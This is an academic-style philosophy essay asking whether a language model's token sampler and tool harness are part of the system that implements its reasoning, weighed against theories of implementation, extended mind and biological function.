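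Pre-filling, a common procedure in data centres, runs the network without a sampler. When a conversation moves to another server, the new machine usually has to rebuild the vectors that the network had stored. Beckmann and Butlin explain that it does this by running the network over the existing text. The network goes through essentially the same computations as before, but each token comes from the transcript. The machine therefore implements the next-token function at every position but not the generating process, because the transcript would continue with "Wait" even if the logits had overwhelmingly favoured "So". Like the labelled rock, it matches the run that happened but would not have followed a different one.

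The sampler's place in the generating process doesn't depend on its history. If an engineer who has never seen the model writes a sampler this morning, that sampler is part of the implementing system as soon as it runs. The same is true of a harness if the process includes tool calls and summaries, because the harness then carries out the rules for running a tool or replacing old text.

One can also describe the machine so that the sampler falls outside it. The network, together with the vectors it has stored from earlier tokens, implements an automaton that takes one token at a time as input and outputs logits. The sampler is then part of the environment that supplies the input. Under Chalmers's theory, whether the machine fits either description is an objective question, but the theory doesn't determine which one describes the model's reasoning.

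Other theories of implementation don't settle this either. *Implementing artificial consciousness* (Dung and Kersten, 2024) compares Chalmers's theory with two rivals. On semantic theories, physical states take part in a computation only if they represent something. The pseudo-random number represents nothing in the problem, so a strict semantic theory might exclude the random draw from the computation but include the text. On mechanistic theories, which Dung and Kersten prefer, a computing system is a mechanism whose organised parts have the function of processing signals by a rule, whatever the signals are made of. The network and sampler together meet this condition, with the function of writing text, but so does the network alone, with the function of computing logits.

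### Looking for a boundary in the hardware

The network and the sampler have no border between them comparable to skin, which is an obvious place to start when asking where a person ends. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, explains that ordinary computer memory is generic and that the same processors perform different functions from one moment to the next. He defines "enbrainment" as the degree to which dedicated hardware carries out each major part of an algorithm. Brains have a fair amount of it, while today's AI systems have very little.

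One of his examples is a service that produces random numbers from atmospheric noise. Its receivers and circuits always do the same job, but they do it for lotteries, games and researchers, so they are not dedicated to any one system. If a sampler fetched its numbers from this service, excluding the service for that reason would mean excluding the network too, because the chips that run the network are also shared. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) takes as its starting point that clusters of these chips often interweave the computations for many different chats.

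An earlier proposal has the same result. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) suggests that a part may have to play its role through its own causal powers, as a neuron does when it stimulates its neighbours. Numbers in computer memory do nothing until a processor reads them, so this requirement would rule out the weights at least as firmly as the sampler. Dung and Kersten reject such demands as general conditions on implementation, because they would imply that an ordinary laptop computes nothing.

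Shiller also distinguishes two ways of looking for minds. We can start with a coherent physical object and check whether its parts have the right organisation, or start with the organisation and include whatever objects take part in it. Only the second approach is of much use here, because there is no physical border between the network and the sampler. The organisation to look for could be either the next-token function or the generating process.

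### What co-adaptation could add

A network with random, untrained weights also implements a generating process when it runs with a sampler. Its output is gibberish, but its rules have the same form as a trained model's. Chalmers doesn't require a computation to mean anything, and he points out that a physical system can implement even a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules. The sampler is as much a part of the untrained system as it is of the best reasoning model, so adapting the weights to the sampler can't make it more a part of the system.

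Co-adaptation may still give a reason to identify the model's reasoning with the generating process instead of the next-token function. Reinforcement learning rewards finished texts, so it adjusts the weights to make the whole process succeed. Some features of the logits are hard to explain without this. In the earlier example with 1,000 two-way choices, a margin of 9 between the logits was far more than the right token needed to rank first, but too small for reliable sampling at temperature 1.3. A full explanation of why training widens such a margin has to mention that tokens are sampled. If what training improved is also what reasons, then the reasoning is the generating process, and the sampler is part of what implements it.

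This is a modest reason. An archer's aim may adapt over years to one bow, and shooting takes both archer and bow, but the archer still judges the distance alone. Similarly, one could grant that training improved the generating process and still hold that the thinking in it happens in the network.

Another reason to choose the generating process doesn't depend on shared training. In a long written solution, later steps use the results of earlier ones, and the sampler picks which results get written. If the model writes "x = 7" where it might have written "x = 8", it continues from 7. This is equally true of the model in *s1*, which learned its reasoning by imitation. Co-adaptation can strengthen the case for the generating process, but most of that case holds without it.

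### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have a well-known objection to arguments of this kind, which they direct at the extended mind, the idea that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled when they affect each other, but that doesn't make one part of the other. For example, a nerve releases a chemical that makes a muscle contract, but the release is not part of the contraction.

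Andy Clark, the main defender of the extended mind, proposed conditions for counting a resource as part of someone's thinking. The resource should be reliably available and typically used, and the person should be able to get its information easily and accept it more or less automatically. A sampler meets these conditions better than any notebook, since it runs at every token and the token it selects enters the context without any check. But Adams and Aizawa think such conditions describe very close coupling, and that no amount of coupling makes a resource part of the thinking.

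Breathing is a counterexample to this objection's third premise. Breathing requires both lungs and air, so the premise would make air part of the respiratory system. That is clearly wrong, because air is what the system moves.

The lungs and the diaphragm, the muscle beneath them, depend on each other in the same way. The lungs barely fill without the diaphragm, and the diaphragm can't produce a breath without the lungs. Yet the diaphragm is part of the respiratory system, because its contraction is one of the steps in breathing. We therefore have to distinguish the muscle from the air by their roles in breathing rather than by mutual dependence.

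This suggests the best reply to Adams and Aizawa. A defender of the integration argument can stop inferring that something is part of a system from the fact that the system depends on it, and start from the process instead. Generating a chain of reasoning includes picking one token from many, which the sampler does, so the sampler is more like the diaphragm than the air. The reply works equally well for a mechanical ventilator, which does the diaphragm's work without having adapted to the patient. But the reply assumes that the reasoning is the generating process, just as the example assumes that the process in question is breathing. Someone interested only in how oxygen enters the blood can leave the diaphragm outside the system and treat it as what delivers the air.

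Adams and Aizawa would still ask what makes the draw a *cognitive* step. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they name two mistakes behind the extended mind: confusing coupling with constitution, and neglecting the question of what distinguishes cognition from other processes. They answer that cognition involves states with "non-derived" content, which is content that doesn't come from a social convention. The word "dog" means dogs because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about dogs doesn't get its meaning from a convention.

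Adams and Aizawa don't require every part of a cognitive process to have non-derived content, so the random draw could be part of one even though a pseudo-random number has neither derived nor non-derived content. Nerve cells sometimes fire at random, and nobody concludes that those cells lie outside the brain's thinking. The written tokens are a bigger obstacle to counting the generating process as cognitive, because their meaning in English is conventional. If non-derived content exists anywhere in a language model, it is more likely to be in the vectors inside the network than in the text. A follower of Adams and Aizawa who accepted this would have a principled reason to say that the cognitive system ends at the network's boundary.

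### What a collapse under substitution shows

The measured losses do not settle this dispute. When a model trained in one harness drops from 57.9% to 19.0% in another, the first harness can look like a missing part of the system, but the drop shows only that the model's performance depends on it.

But organisms also collapse when their surroundings change. Most freshwater fish die in the sea, although the river was never part of the fish. A patient may also die after an incompatible kidney replaces their own, which was part of them. Both deaths show that the organism depended on what was removed or replaced, but not whether that thing was part of the organism. If a collapse is about as likely when the control code is part of the system as when it belongs to the surroundings, observing a collapse gives no reason to prefer either view.

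A component can be part of a system even if replacing it doesn't make performance collapse. A bicycle runs just as well with a replacement chain, but the old chain was still part of it. So neither the weak fit between weights and samplers nor the strong fit in the software-repair test settles whether the sampler or the harness is part of the reasoning system.

### How much passes between them

Another approach is to look for places where a system naturally divides into parts that interact only a little. Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. He described a well-insulated building with rooms divided by thin partitions. The temperature evens out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes one can ignore the other rooms, and over several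 hours only their average temperatures matter.

The philosopher John Haugeland used a related idea in *Mind Embodied and Embedded* (1998). He defined a component as a relatively self-contained part that interacts with the rest of the system through interfaces, and an interface as a point of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and fairly simple. He argued that the brain and the body have no such interface between them. The nerve signals a person uses to type depend on the length and strength of their own fingers, so the same signals would not produce typing if a surgeon connected the nerves to someone else's fingers.

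A token is about as simple an interface as one could design. The sampler returns one choice from a fixed vocabulary, and for a vocabulary of 200,000 that carries at most

$$\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6 \text{ bits}$$

Far more information passes between positions inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin give figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers. To predict what follows the 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. That is about 8.2 million numbers, or 131 million bits if each number takes 16 bits. By Simon's and Haugeland's standards, the network looks like one component and the sampler like another. Operators swap samplers by changing a line of settings, and Haugeland thought this kind of swap was impossible for fingers.

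The sampler itself contributes even less than 17.6 bits, because the logits already determine most of the choice. Most of the information that returns to the network through this channel therefore came from the network. In the running example, the draw resolves only 1.20 bits of uncertainty, and with greedy decoding it resolves none.

There are two good reasons not to treat the narrow channel as the edge of the reasoning system. The first is that the comparison exaggerates the difference. The 8.2 million numbers are not all new information, because anyone with the weights can recompute them from the text, apart from small rounding differences. That text is a hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, which carry at most about 1,760 bits.

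The other is that the narrow channel does something the wide one can't. Information moves between positions at each layer, and then up through the layers above. A result that first appears in the output of layer 60 can reach later positions only from layer 61 upwards. A result from the last layer can't reach them this way at all, and can return to the first layer only by affecting which token the sampler picks. A chain of dependent computations that never passes through a chosen token is therefore limited to 80 layers, however long the text. A chain that passes through 1,000 newly generated tokens can go through up to 80,000. Any reasoning that needs more successive steps than the network has layers must go through the decoder, at most 17.6 bits at a time.

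A narrow interface can also separate two components of the same system. A simple thermostat sends a boiler one bit, on or off. The thermostat isn't part of the boiler, but both are parts of the heating system. Haugeland's standard supports treating the sampler and the network as distinct components, but not the further claim that the reasoning takes place in only one of them.

The harness interacts with the network less often than the sampler does, but each interaction can have a larger effect. Between tool calls, the harness doesn't affect the next token, which fits Simon's picture of rooms that one can ignore for a while. But when it replaces 100,000 tokens with a 1,000-token summary, the network has to rebuild its stored vectors from the summary and loses any plan it can't recover from the new text.

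### Where philosophers have located the mind

Several philosophers have asked which entity, if any, has the mind that a user seems to meet when talking with a language model. This question differs slightly from asking what implements a chain of reasoning, but both depend on some of the same facts about what carries over from one token to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin summarise Jonathan Birch as arguing that successive runs of the network share only the transcript and the same abstract weights, which is too weak a link for a lasting mind. On that view, the decoder would provide the main link between runs, since it writes the transcript, but there would be no lasting mind for it to be part of.

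Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections inside the network carry much more than the transcript. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. The word appears in the text only at the end. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. If another model takes over halfway through the line, it may plan a different ending, so they count it as a different mind. If the same model moves to another server, pre-filling restores the plan, and they regard the states as recreated although no sampler has run. This puts the states that matter to them inside the network. (They also consider the personas that a model adopts as candidates, and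 don't think the virtual instance clearly beats them.)

Chalmers gives more weight to the conversation. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the model's side of a chat as a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation-based memory. Such a thread can continue when a different model takes over, so the software that stores and passes on the text matters much more on his account than on Beckmann and Butlin's.

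The same software can also be used to argue against a lasting mind. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that the apparent speaker has continuity partly because the control code keeps rebuilding it, and adds that "a persona can persist because infrastructure remembers it". In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reject Birch's claim that such characters are only projections by the user, even though several models may help produce one. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways of framing an AI's self, including as the weights alone and as the whole system with its scaffolding.

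None of these positions settles whether the sampler is part of the generating process. One could agree with Beckmann and Butlin that any mind is in the network and still hold that the network can carry out a long proof only together with the sampler, much as a mathematician's proof may involve more than the mathematician.

### Agent and environment

Reinforcement learning has its own convention for separating an agent from its environment. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto divide every problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds with new situations and rewards. They generally count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This often puts the boundary closer to the agent than one might expect, since a robot's motors and sensors usually count as environment, and so would a person's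 muscles.

By this rule, most of the harness belongs to the environment. A model can trigger a search but can't control what the search engine returns. The rule is less clear about the sampler. If the action is a token, picking it is part of what the agent does, so the sampler is part of the agent. If the action is the list of logits, the sampler is part of the environment, which converts the logits into a token, partly at random. Both descriptions give the same expected reward for every setting of the weights, and therefore the same gradient, so training can't favour one over the other.

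Under the rule, the boundary also moves when the technology changes. AutoDeco adds networks that set the temperature at each step. If those networks count as part of the agent, the agent controls the temperature. A model that can rewrite its harness files, as in HASE, controls some of what would otherwise be its environment.

Sutton and Barto treat the boundary as the designer's choice, made to suit the problem. When the question is who or what performed an action, Gertler and colleagues treat the model and harness together as the acting system. For example, a company that wants to know whether a model deleted a file needs to know which tools and permissions the harness gave it. But a researcher studying why the network preferred one token to another can usually take the context as given and ignore the harness and the sampler.

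### Integration by degrees

If the boundary depends on the purpose, it may be better to ask how closely two things work together than whether one is part of the other. Richard Heersmink (2015), in *Dimensions of Integration in Embedded and Extended Cognitive Systems*, proposes eight dimensions for describing people and the tools they think with. Each is a matter of degree, and he doesn't set a threshold at which a tool becomes part of the mind. Two of the eight concern how transparent a tool is to its user, which has no obvious counterpart for a network. The other six apply fairly naturally:

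| Dimension | Sampler | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow: how much passes, and in which directions | Both ways at every token, but at most 17.6 bits back | Both ways in larger blocks, less often |
| Reliability: whether it is there when needed | At every token | In tasks with tools, but many problems need none |
| Durability: how long the relationship lasts | Until an operator changes the settings | Until the next revision or a change of product |
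| Trust: whether its information is accepted without checks | The token enters the context unchecked | Results enter unchecked, though the model may question them later |
| Individualisation: how far it suits one particular partner | Very little | Sometimes, though often a level of ability |
| Transformation: how far using it has changed the partner | Somewhat, mainly in the size of the margins | Often a great deal |

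The sampler is more closely integrated than the harness in reliability, but less so in individualisation and transformation. Adding up the rows would not settle which is more integrated overall, because we would first have to decide how much each row should count. Someone who cares about what happens while the model runs will give most weight to information flow and reliability, on which the sampler has a good case for being part of the system, whatever its history.

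Co-adaptation mainly affects the last two rows. Individualisation measures how far developers have fitted the control code to the weights, and transformation measures how far training has fitted the weights to the control code. On Heersmink's scheme, co-adaptation is evidence of closer integration, but a sampler can be indispensable at every step with very little co-adaptation.

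## From shared training to being part of the system

A new sampler can pick tokens as well as one that ran throughout training, so an argument based on what the components do now has no need of their past. The historical version of the integration argument relies on that past:

Reinforcement learning trained the weights in episodes that included the control code, and it rewarded only what the weights and the code achieved together. So the function of the weights is to solve tasks jointly with the code. Components that have their functions only when they operate together belong to one system, so the control code is part of the system that implements the model's reasoning.

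The search model trained by Jin and colleagues illustrates this version well. Training made it write a closing marker after each query because the marker triggered a search, which often led to a right answer. To explain why the weights now give the marker a high logit there, we have to mention the stop rule and the search engine.

### Functions that come from history

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a theory that derives a thing's functions from its history. Millikan calls these proper functions, where "proper" means the thing's own and carries no praise. Roughly, a thing can get a proper function in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things that did a job, and exist partly because they did it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and have offspring. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their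 function, because thumping didn't help keep hearts in existence. Alternatively, a thing can be the product of something that has the function of getting a job done by making such things. A can opener of an entirely new design gets its function this way, from its inventor's purpose. A thing keeps its function even when it can't perform it, so a diseased heart is still for pumping and a useless can opener is still for opening cans.

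Gradient descent changes one set of weights in small steps rather than selecting among competing sets, so trained weights, unlike hearts, aren't copies of successful ancestors. But developers train the model to solve problems, and that purpose can give the weights a function.

Particular habits can have functions too. Millikan (2021) holds in *Biofunctions* that what an animal learns by trial and error has functions derived from those of its learning mechanisms. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends this view against critics who say that, on such theories, traits that first appear during a lifetime can't have functions. Millikan also requires that a trait has lasted because it correlated with some benefit, and establishing that correlation takes failures as well as successes. GRPO provides both by comparing the attempts in a group.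 It is therefore reasonable to grant that the closing marker has the function of stopping the decoder so that the harness can run the search.

### Fellow part or background condition

Everything with a function depends on circumstances to perform it. Millikan calls the circumstances in which a thing's predecessors succeeded its Normal conditions. These need not be average. Most newly hatched green turtles die on their way to the sea, so the Normal conditions for hatchlings are those of the few that got through. A shark's Normal conditions include being under water. A honey bee's dance serves to send other workers towards nectar, and one of its Normal conditions is that workers are there to watch it.

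A decoder that stops at the closing marker is a Normal condition for the weights in the same sense, but that doesn't settle whether it is part of the system. A shark's gills need water flowing over them and a heart pumping blood through them. An account of how gills came to have their function has to mention both, although the heart is part of the shark and the water is not. As Millikan points out, the most important factor in an evolved trait's environment is usually the rest of the organism. So the historical version still needs a way to tell parts of the system from its surroundings.

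Millikan proposes leaving out of an organism whatever it doesn't reproduce. A hermit crab protects its soft body with a shell that a snail grew. Because hermit crabs don't make these shells, she thinks it more reasonable to treat the shell as a supporting condition than as part of the crab. She treats the eggs we eat and the oxygen we breathe the same way.

This rule doesn't carry over well to software. It reflects how an organism's body is built in each generation, but for a model it mostly reflects how someone packaged the files. People who download an open model usually run its weights with a separate program such as vLLM, which makes the sampler look like a borrowed shell. If a company instead copies the weights, decoder and harness together onto each of its servers, its sampler would count as a part, even though the two samplers may run identical code.

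Elsewhere Millikan described the system more broadly. Buller's *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* quotes a 1993 passage in which she equates being in Normal conditions with being "part of a wider intact system". The historical version requires such a wider system, but a shark's wider system includes the sea. If the decoder is part of the network's system only in the way the sea is part of the shark's, a critic can accept the claim and still call the decoder surroundings.

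Buller argues that a component's function is much narrower than Millikan supposed, and one of his two tests is what people would repair when the system fails. If a room stays dark because the bulb is dead, nobody replaces the switch, because it has done its job of directing the current. Lighting the room is therefore not the switch's own function. Similarly, if the search model ran with a decoder that ignored the model's closing marker, an engineer would restore the stop string and leave the weights alone, which suggests that the weights' function is only to give the right logits.

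The other test is which effects a device checks or prepares for before it acts. A video recorder turns its spindle only if there is a cassette inside, but it does so even if the tape in the cassette has snapped. It therefore controls the turning of the cassette's wheel but not the winding of the tape. A network computes its logits without checking what sampler will receive them, so by this test, too, its function ends with the logits.

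The repair test gives an unclear result when two working components don't suit each other. If a model writes its tool calls in a format that a new harness can't read, an engineer can add a translator to the harness or train an adapter for the weights, so the choice of repair doesn't show which component was at fault.

Even where the tests are clear, they don't put the decoder outside the system. A switch is part of a lighting circuit although its own function is only to direct current. If Buller is right, the second step of the historical version fails, because we can describe the weights' function without mentioning joint operation. The conclusion could still be true for another reason.

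### Piccinini's computing mechanisms

Chalmers's theory of implementation concerns only causal structure, so functions play no role in it. They are central to Piccinini's (2007) account in *Computing Mechanisms*. On this account, a mechanism has components with functions, and it can do what it does because of how those components are organised. A computing mechanism has the function of producing strings of symbols from other strings, and possibly from its internal states, according to a general rule. An engineer can explain a calculator by its processor, memory, keys and display, then explain the processor by its circuits, and so on down to the logic gates.

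Having a function also makes mistakes possible. A faulty calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 is still a calculator, because its function is to give the sum. Hurricanes and planetary systems have no such function, so they don't compute and can't miscompute.

A network running with a decoder fits this account well. If the state of the pseudo-random number generator counts as an internal state, then a rule maps the prompt and that state to the whole text, and the sampler clearly helps carry out that rule. This seems to provide the link between function and implementation that the historical version lacks.

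But Piccinini doesn't make functions depend on history. In the 2007 paper, he stays neutral between theories of function and declines to adopt the one based on past selection. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, on the Brains Blog, he describes functions as contributions to the goals of organisms, and he adds in reply to a reader that they depend on present causal powers.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, give two examples of functions without a history of selection. A mutation may let a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, which helps it survive before selection has had time to act. A newly invented gadget can also have a function from the start. But they require the contribution to be regular. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, that doesn't give headaches the function of saving people from bombs.

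A new sampler in regular use would therefore have the function of picking tokens for the same reason as a sampler used in training, and either could be a component of a mechanism that writes text. Piccinini's account supports the historical version's conclusion but doesn't require shared training.

*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* proposes to identify what a system computes by its most proximal function, the one closest to the system itself. Like other mechanistic theories, this account allows both the network alone and the network with its decoder to count as computing mechanisms. The most proximal function is presumably to produce logits for the network alone, and to produce tokens for the network with its decoder. We have to choose the system before we can apply the rule, so the rule can't determine whether the decoder is part of the system.

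### Stoves, wasps and mitochondria

Biology has many cases of mutual adaptation that test whether things that shape each other are therefore parts of one system. Cooking is one of the clearest. It softens food and breaks down some of the starch and protein before anyone eats it. Humans have small teeth and jaws for an ape, which suits a soft diet, and cooks have spent thousands of years adapting their methods to human stomachs. Cooking and the human body have shaped each other and work together on one task, but that does not make a stove a digestive organ.

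Being outside the body doesn't exclude the stove. Many spiders pour digestive fluid onto their prey and suck up the result, so much of their digestion happens outside them. But the spider secretes the fluid, whereas people build stoves and can share, sell or replace them.

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings in ways that affect how well suited they are to them, as beavers do by building dams. Sterelny (2018), in *Culture and the Extended Phenotype*, argues that the cases philosophers describe as extended minds are special cases of niche construction. Control code could be described in a similar way. A harness could be a niche that developers built for a model, and training could have adapted the model to it. This would explain why the two fit together without making the harness part of what reasons.

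Fig trees and fig wasps are even more closely matched than people and stoves. A female wasp crawls into a fig, pollinates its flowers and lays her eggs there, and her young develop inside. Neither species can reproduce without the other. They have evolved to suit each other over tens of millions of years, but biologists count them as two organisms.

Mitochondria, which supply cells with most of their energy, show that becoming part of a system can take more than shared training. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that entered another cell. Over time, most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus or disappeared, and most animals now inherit their mitochondria through the mother's egg. Mitochondria can no longer live or reproduce by themselves. Biologists count them as parts of the cell because they and the cell reproduce as a unit.

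Animals and the microbes that live in them are an intermediate case between the wasps and the mitochondria, and biologists have long disagreed about them. Some treat a host and all its microbes as a single unit on which natural selection acts. In 2015 Nancy Moran and Daniel Sloan warned that mutual benefit isn't enough to show this. Angela Douglas and John Werren argued in 2016 that selection on the whole unit requires partners that stay together from one generation to the next, but many hosts acquire their microbes anew. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, for instance, has a special organ for glowing bacteria, but each young squid collects its bacteria from seawater.

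Most weights and control code resemble the squid and its bacteria more than the cell and its mitochondria, because an open model's weights may run in hundreds of harnesses and a harness may work with a dozen models. The closest pairs occur in joint training, where a system such as HarnessForge keeps a harness together with the adapter trained for it. Even there, being selected together might not make them one reasoner, just as each ant in a colony has its own gut even though selection can act on the colony as a whole.

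A defender of the historical version can reply that these comparisons set too high a standard. Biologists care about inheritance because they want to know what evolves, whereas a reasoning system doesn't need offspring. This reply is fair, but it gives up the best biological reason for treating some co-adapted partners as one thing. The defender then needs another way to explain why the weights and a harness differ from figs and wasps.

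Another reply is to count the stove as part of the system that turns raw food into nutrients, as the diaphragm is part of the system that breathes. But then a newly bought microwave oven would also be part of that system, even though microwave ovens had no role in human evolution.

### The same weights without the same past

Copies are useful here because they let one change the history and leave everything else alone. The historical version gives different answers from the simpler version based on present dependence:

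| Case | Shared training decides | Present dependence decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights run in a harness that is new to them | The harness is not a part | The harness is a part |
| A student model learns only from transcripts, then runs with its teacher's sampler | The sampler is a part for the teacher but not for the student | The sampler is a part for both |
| A duplicate of a trained model appears by chance and runs with the same control code | The control code is not a part | The control code is a part |

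The model that Peng and colleagues trained still solved many software problems in Kimi-CLI, a harness absent from its training. Kimi-CLI did the same work as the familiar harnesses, but on the strict historical version it was outside the implementing system. On that version, if an operator switched from a familiar harness to a new one halfway through a task, the system would lose a part even though the new harness had taken over the old one's work.

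The defender could describe the function more generally, as Millikan requires for functions in biology. The balance organs in the inner ear evolved in Earth's gravity, but their function is to help keep us upright in gravity of any strength, so astronauts on the Moon still use them for that function. The weights' function could likewise be to work with any program that runs their tool calls and returns the results. Kimi-CLI would then qualify as a partner, but it would qualify because of what it does, since it had no part in the training.

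A distilled student is trained differently from its teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, learned by imitating QwQ-32B, without a sampler of its own. If both models now run with the same sampler and write the same solution, it would be strange to count the sampler as part of one reasoner but not the other.

Millikan's theory can avoid this result, because copies can inherit functions. A mispronounced word can keep the function of the word the speaker was copying. Similarly, a closing marker that a student has learned from its teacher's transcripts can inherit the function of stopping a decoder. This defence replaces co-adaptation with descent from something that once worked with a decoder, so the student and the decoder need not have adjusted to each other.

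The duplicate is a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which *What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond, 2025) retells. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a creature physically identical to Davidson. This Swampman answers questions and makes plans just as Davidson would, but it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything.

For a model, the accident would be a random number generator producing an exact copy of the trained weights. A file of a billion 16-bit weights has about 10<sup>4,800,000,000</sup> possible contents, so this will never happen. If it did, the copy would give the same logits as the trained model for every context under the same numerical conditions, and the same sampler would pick the same tokens.

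Millikan accepts that such a double would have no proper functions. Its heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be the heart's function. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She thinks that in the real world, complex working parts are a reliable sign of a function, but that the function itself consists in their history.

Richmond grants that Swampman can't serve as a counterexample to a theory about real organisms, but says it can help show what an explanation depends on. We can take an explanation that scientists actually give, imagine the situation without one of its features, and see whether the explanation still works. If it works just as well, it doesn't depend on that feature. For example, physicists' explanations of quantum experiments would still work in a laboratory with no conscious observers, so "observation" in those explanations doesn't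 require consciousness.

The same method helps with the duplicate. In the running example, the model wrote "Wait" because of its three logits and the pseudo-random number, whether the logits came from months of training or from an accident. Training explains why a network with those logits exists. But an implementing system is whatever realises the computation as it happens, so the relevant explanation is of why the model wrote "Wait", and that doesn't depend on the past.

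A follower of Millikan could still say that the duplicate doesn't reason, because reasoning can go wrong and only a system's history determines what counts as going wrong. But this argument applies to the network as much as to the decoder. It would make history necessary for reasoning without showing which components do the reasoning.

### Graders, optimisers and users

The historical version may also include too much. The grader that scored the attempts and the optimiser, the program that computed the updates, shaped the weights at least as directly as the sampler did. For example, the trained model may put its answer in a box because the grader checked only the box. If being shaped together made things parts of one system, the grader and the optimiser would be part of the same system as a model running on a laptop with neither installed.

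Builders of a stone arch often lay the stones over a wooden frame, which they remove once the arch can stand. The arch matches the frame's curve exactly and would not exist without the frame, but nobody considers the frame part of the finished arch. The defender will want to exclude the grader in the same way, by counting only what is present when the model runs.

This restriction is principled, because something absent while the model runs can't carry out any step of the computation and so can't be part of the system that implements it. But this reason concerns only what happens during the run. It doesn't support the idea that components trained together have a better claim to be part of the system than anything else present.

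A shared history and presence together are also not enough to make something part of the system that reasons. Developers train models on questions like those users ask, and many users have learned to phrase their requests to suit a particular model, so the two have adapted to each other. The user is there at the start of every conversation, but a user who types a problem and leaves while the model solves it is not part of the system that works out the answer.

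A grader can also become part of the system without any change in training. Suppose the checker in best-of-*N* selection is the same program that graded the model's attempts in training. The checker plays no role when the model writes a single answer, but if the model writes eight, the checker determines which one the user sees and is therefore part of the process that selects the final answer.

The defender could require all three conditions, so that a part counts only if it shared the training, is present, and carries out a step of the process. This excludes the optimiser, the idle grader and the user making tea. It also excludes a new sampler that picks every token, only because the sampler was added after training.

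### Many partners in training

Training across many harnesses raises a further difficulty for the historical version. Bai and colleagues trained a model in 18 harnesses, all of which shaped its weights. If a part must also be present, the historical version can count whichever harness is running as a part and exclude the other 17. But the model did almost as well in combinations it had not been trained in as in the plain harness, so having trained with a particular harness made very little difference to how well the two worked together.

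In Millikan's example, a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching the skin to whatever lies behind it. The mechanism has the job of turning the skin brown only because the chameleon is sitting on a brown branch. Likewise, a model trained in many harnesses has the function of working with whatever suitable harness it is placed in. Its job of writing calls in one harness's format follows from that general function and lasts only while that harness is running.

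A model trained to imitate recordings from mini-swe-agent alone has a specific historical tie to that harness, while a model trained in 18 harnesses has a much looser tie to each. If this tie determines whether a harness is part of the system that reasons, then training a model in more harnesses weakens the case for including any one of them. That is odd, because the harness may perform exactly the same functions for both models.
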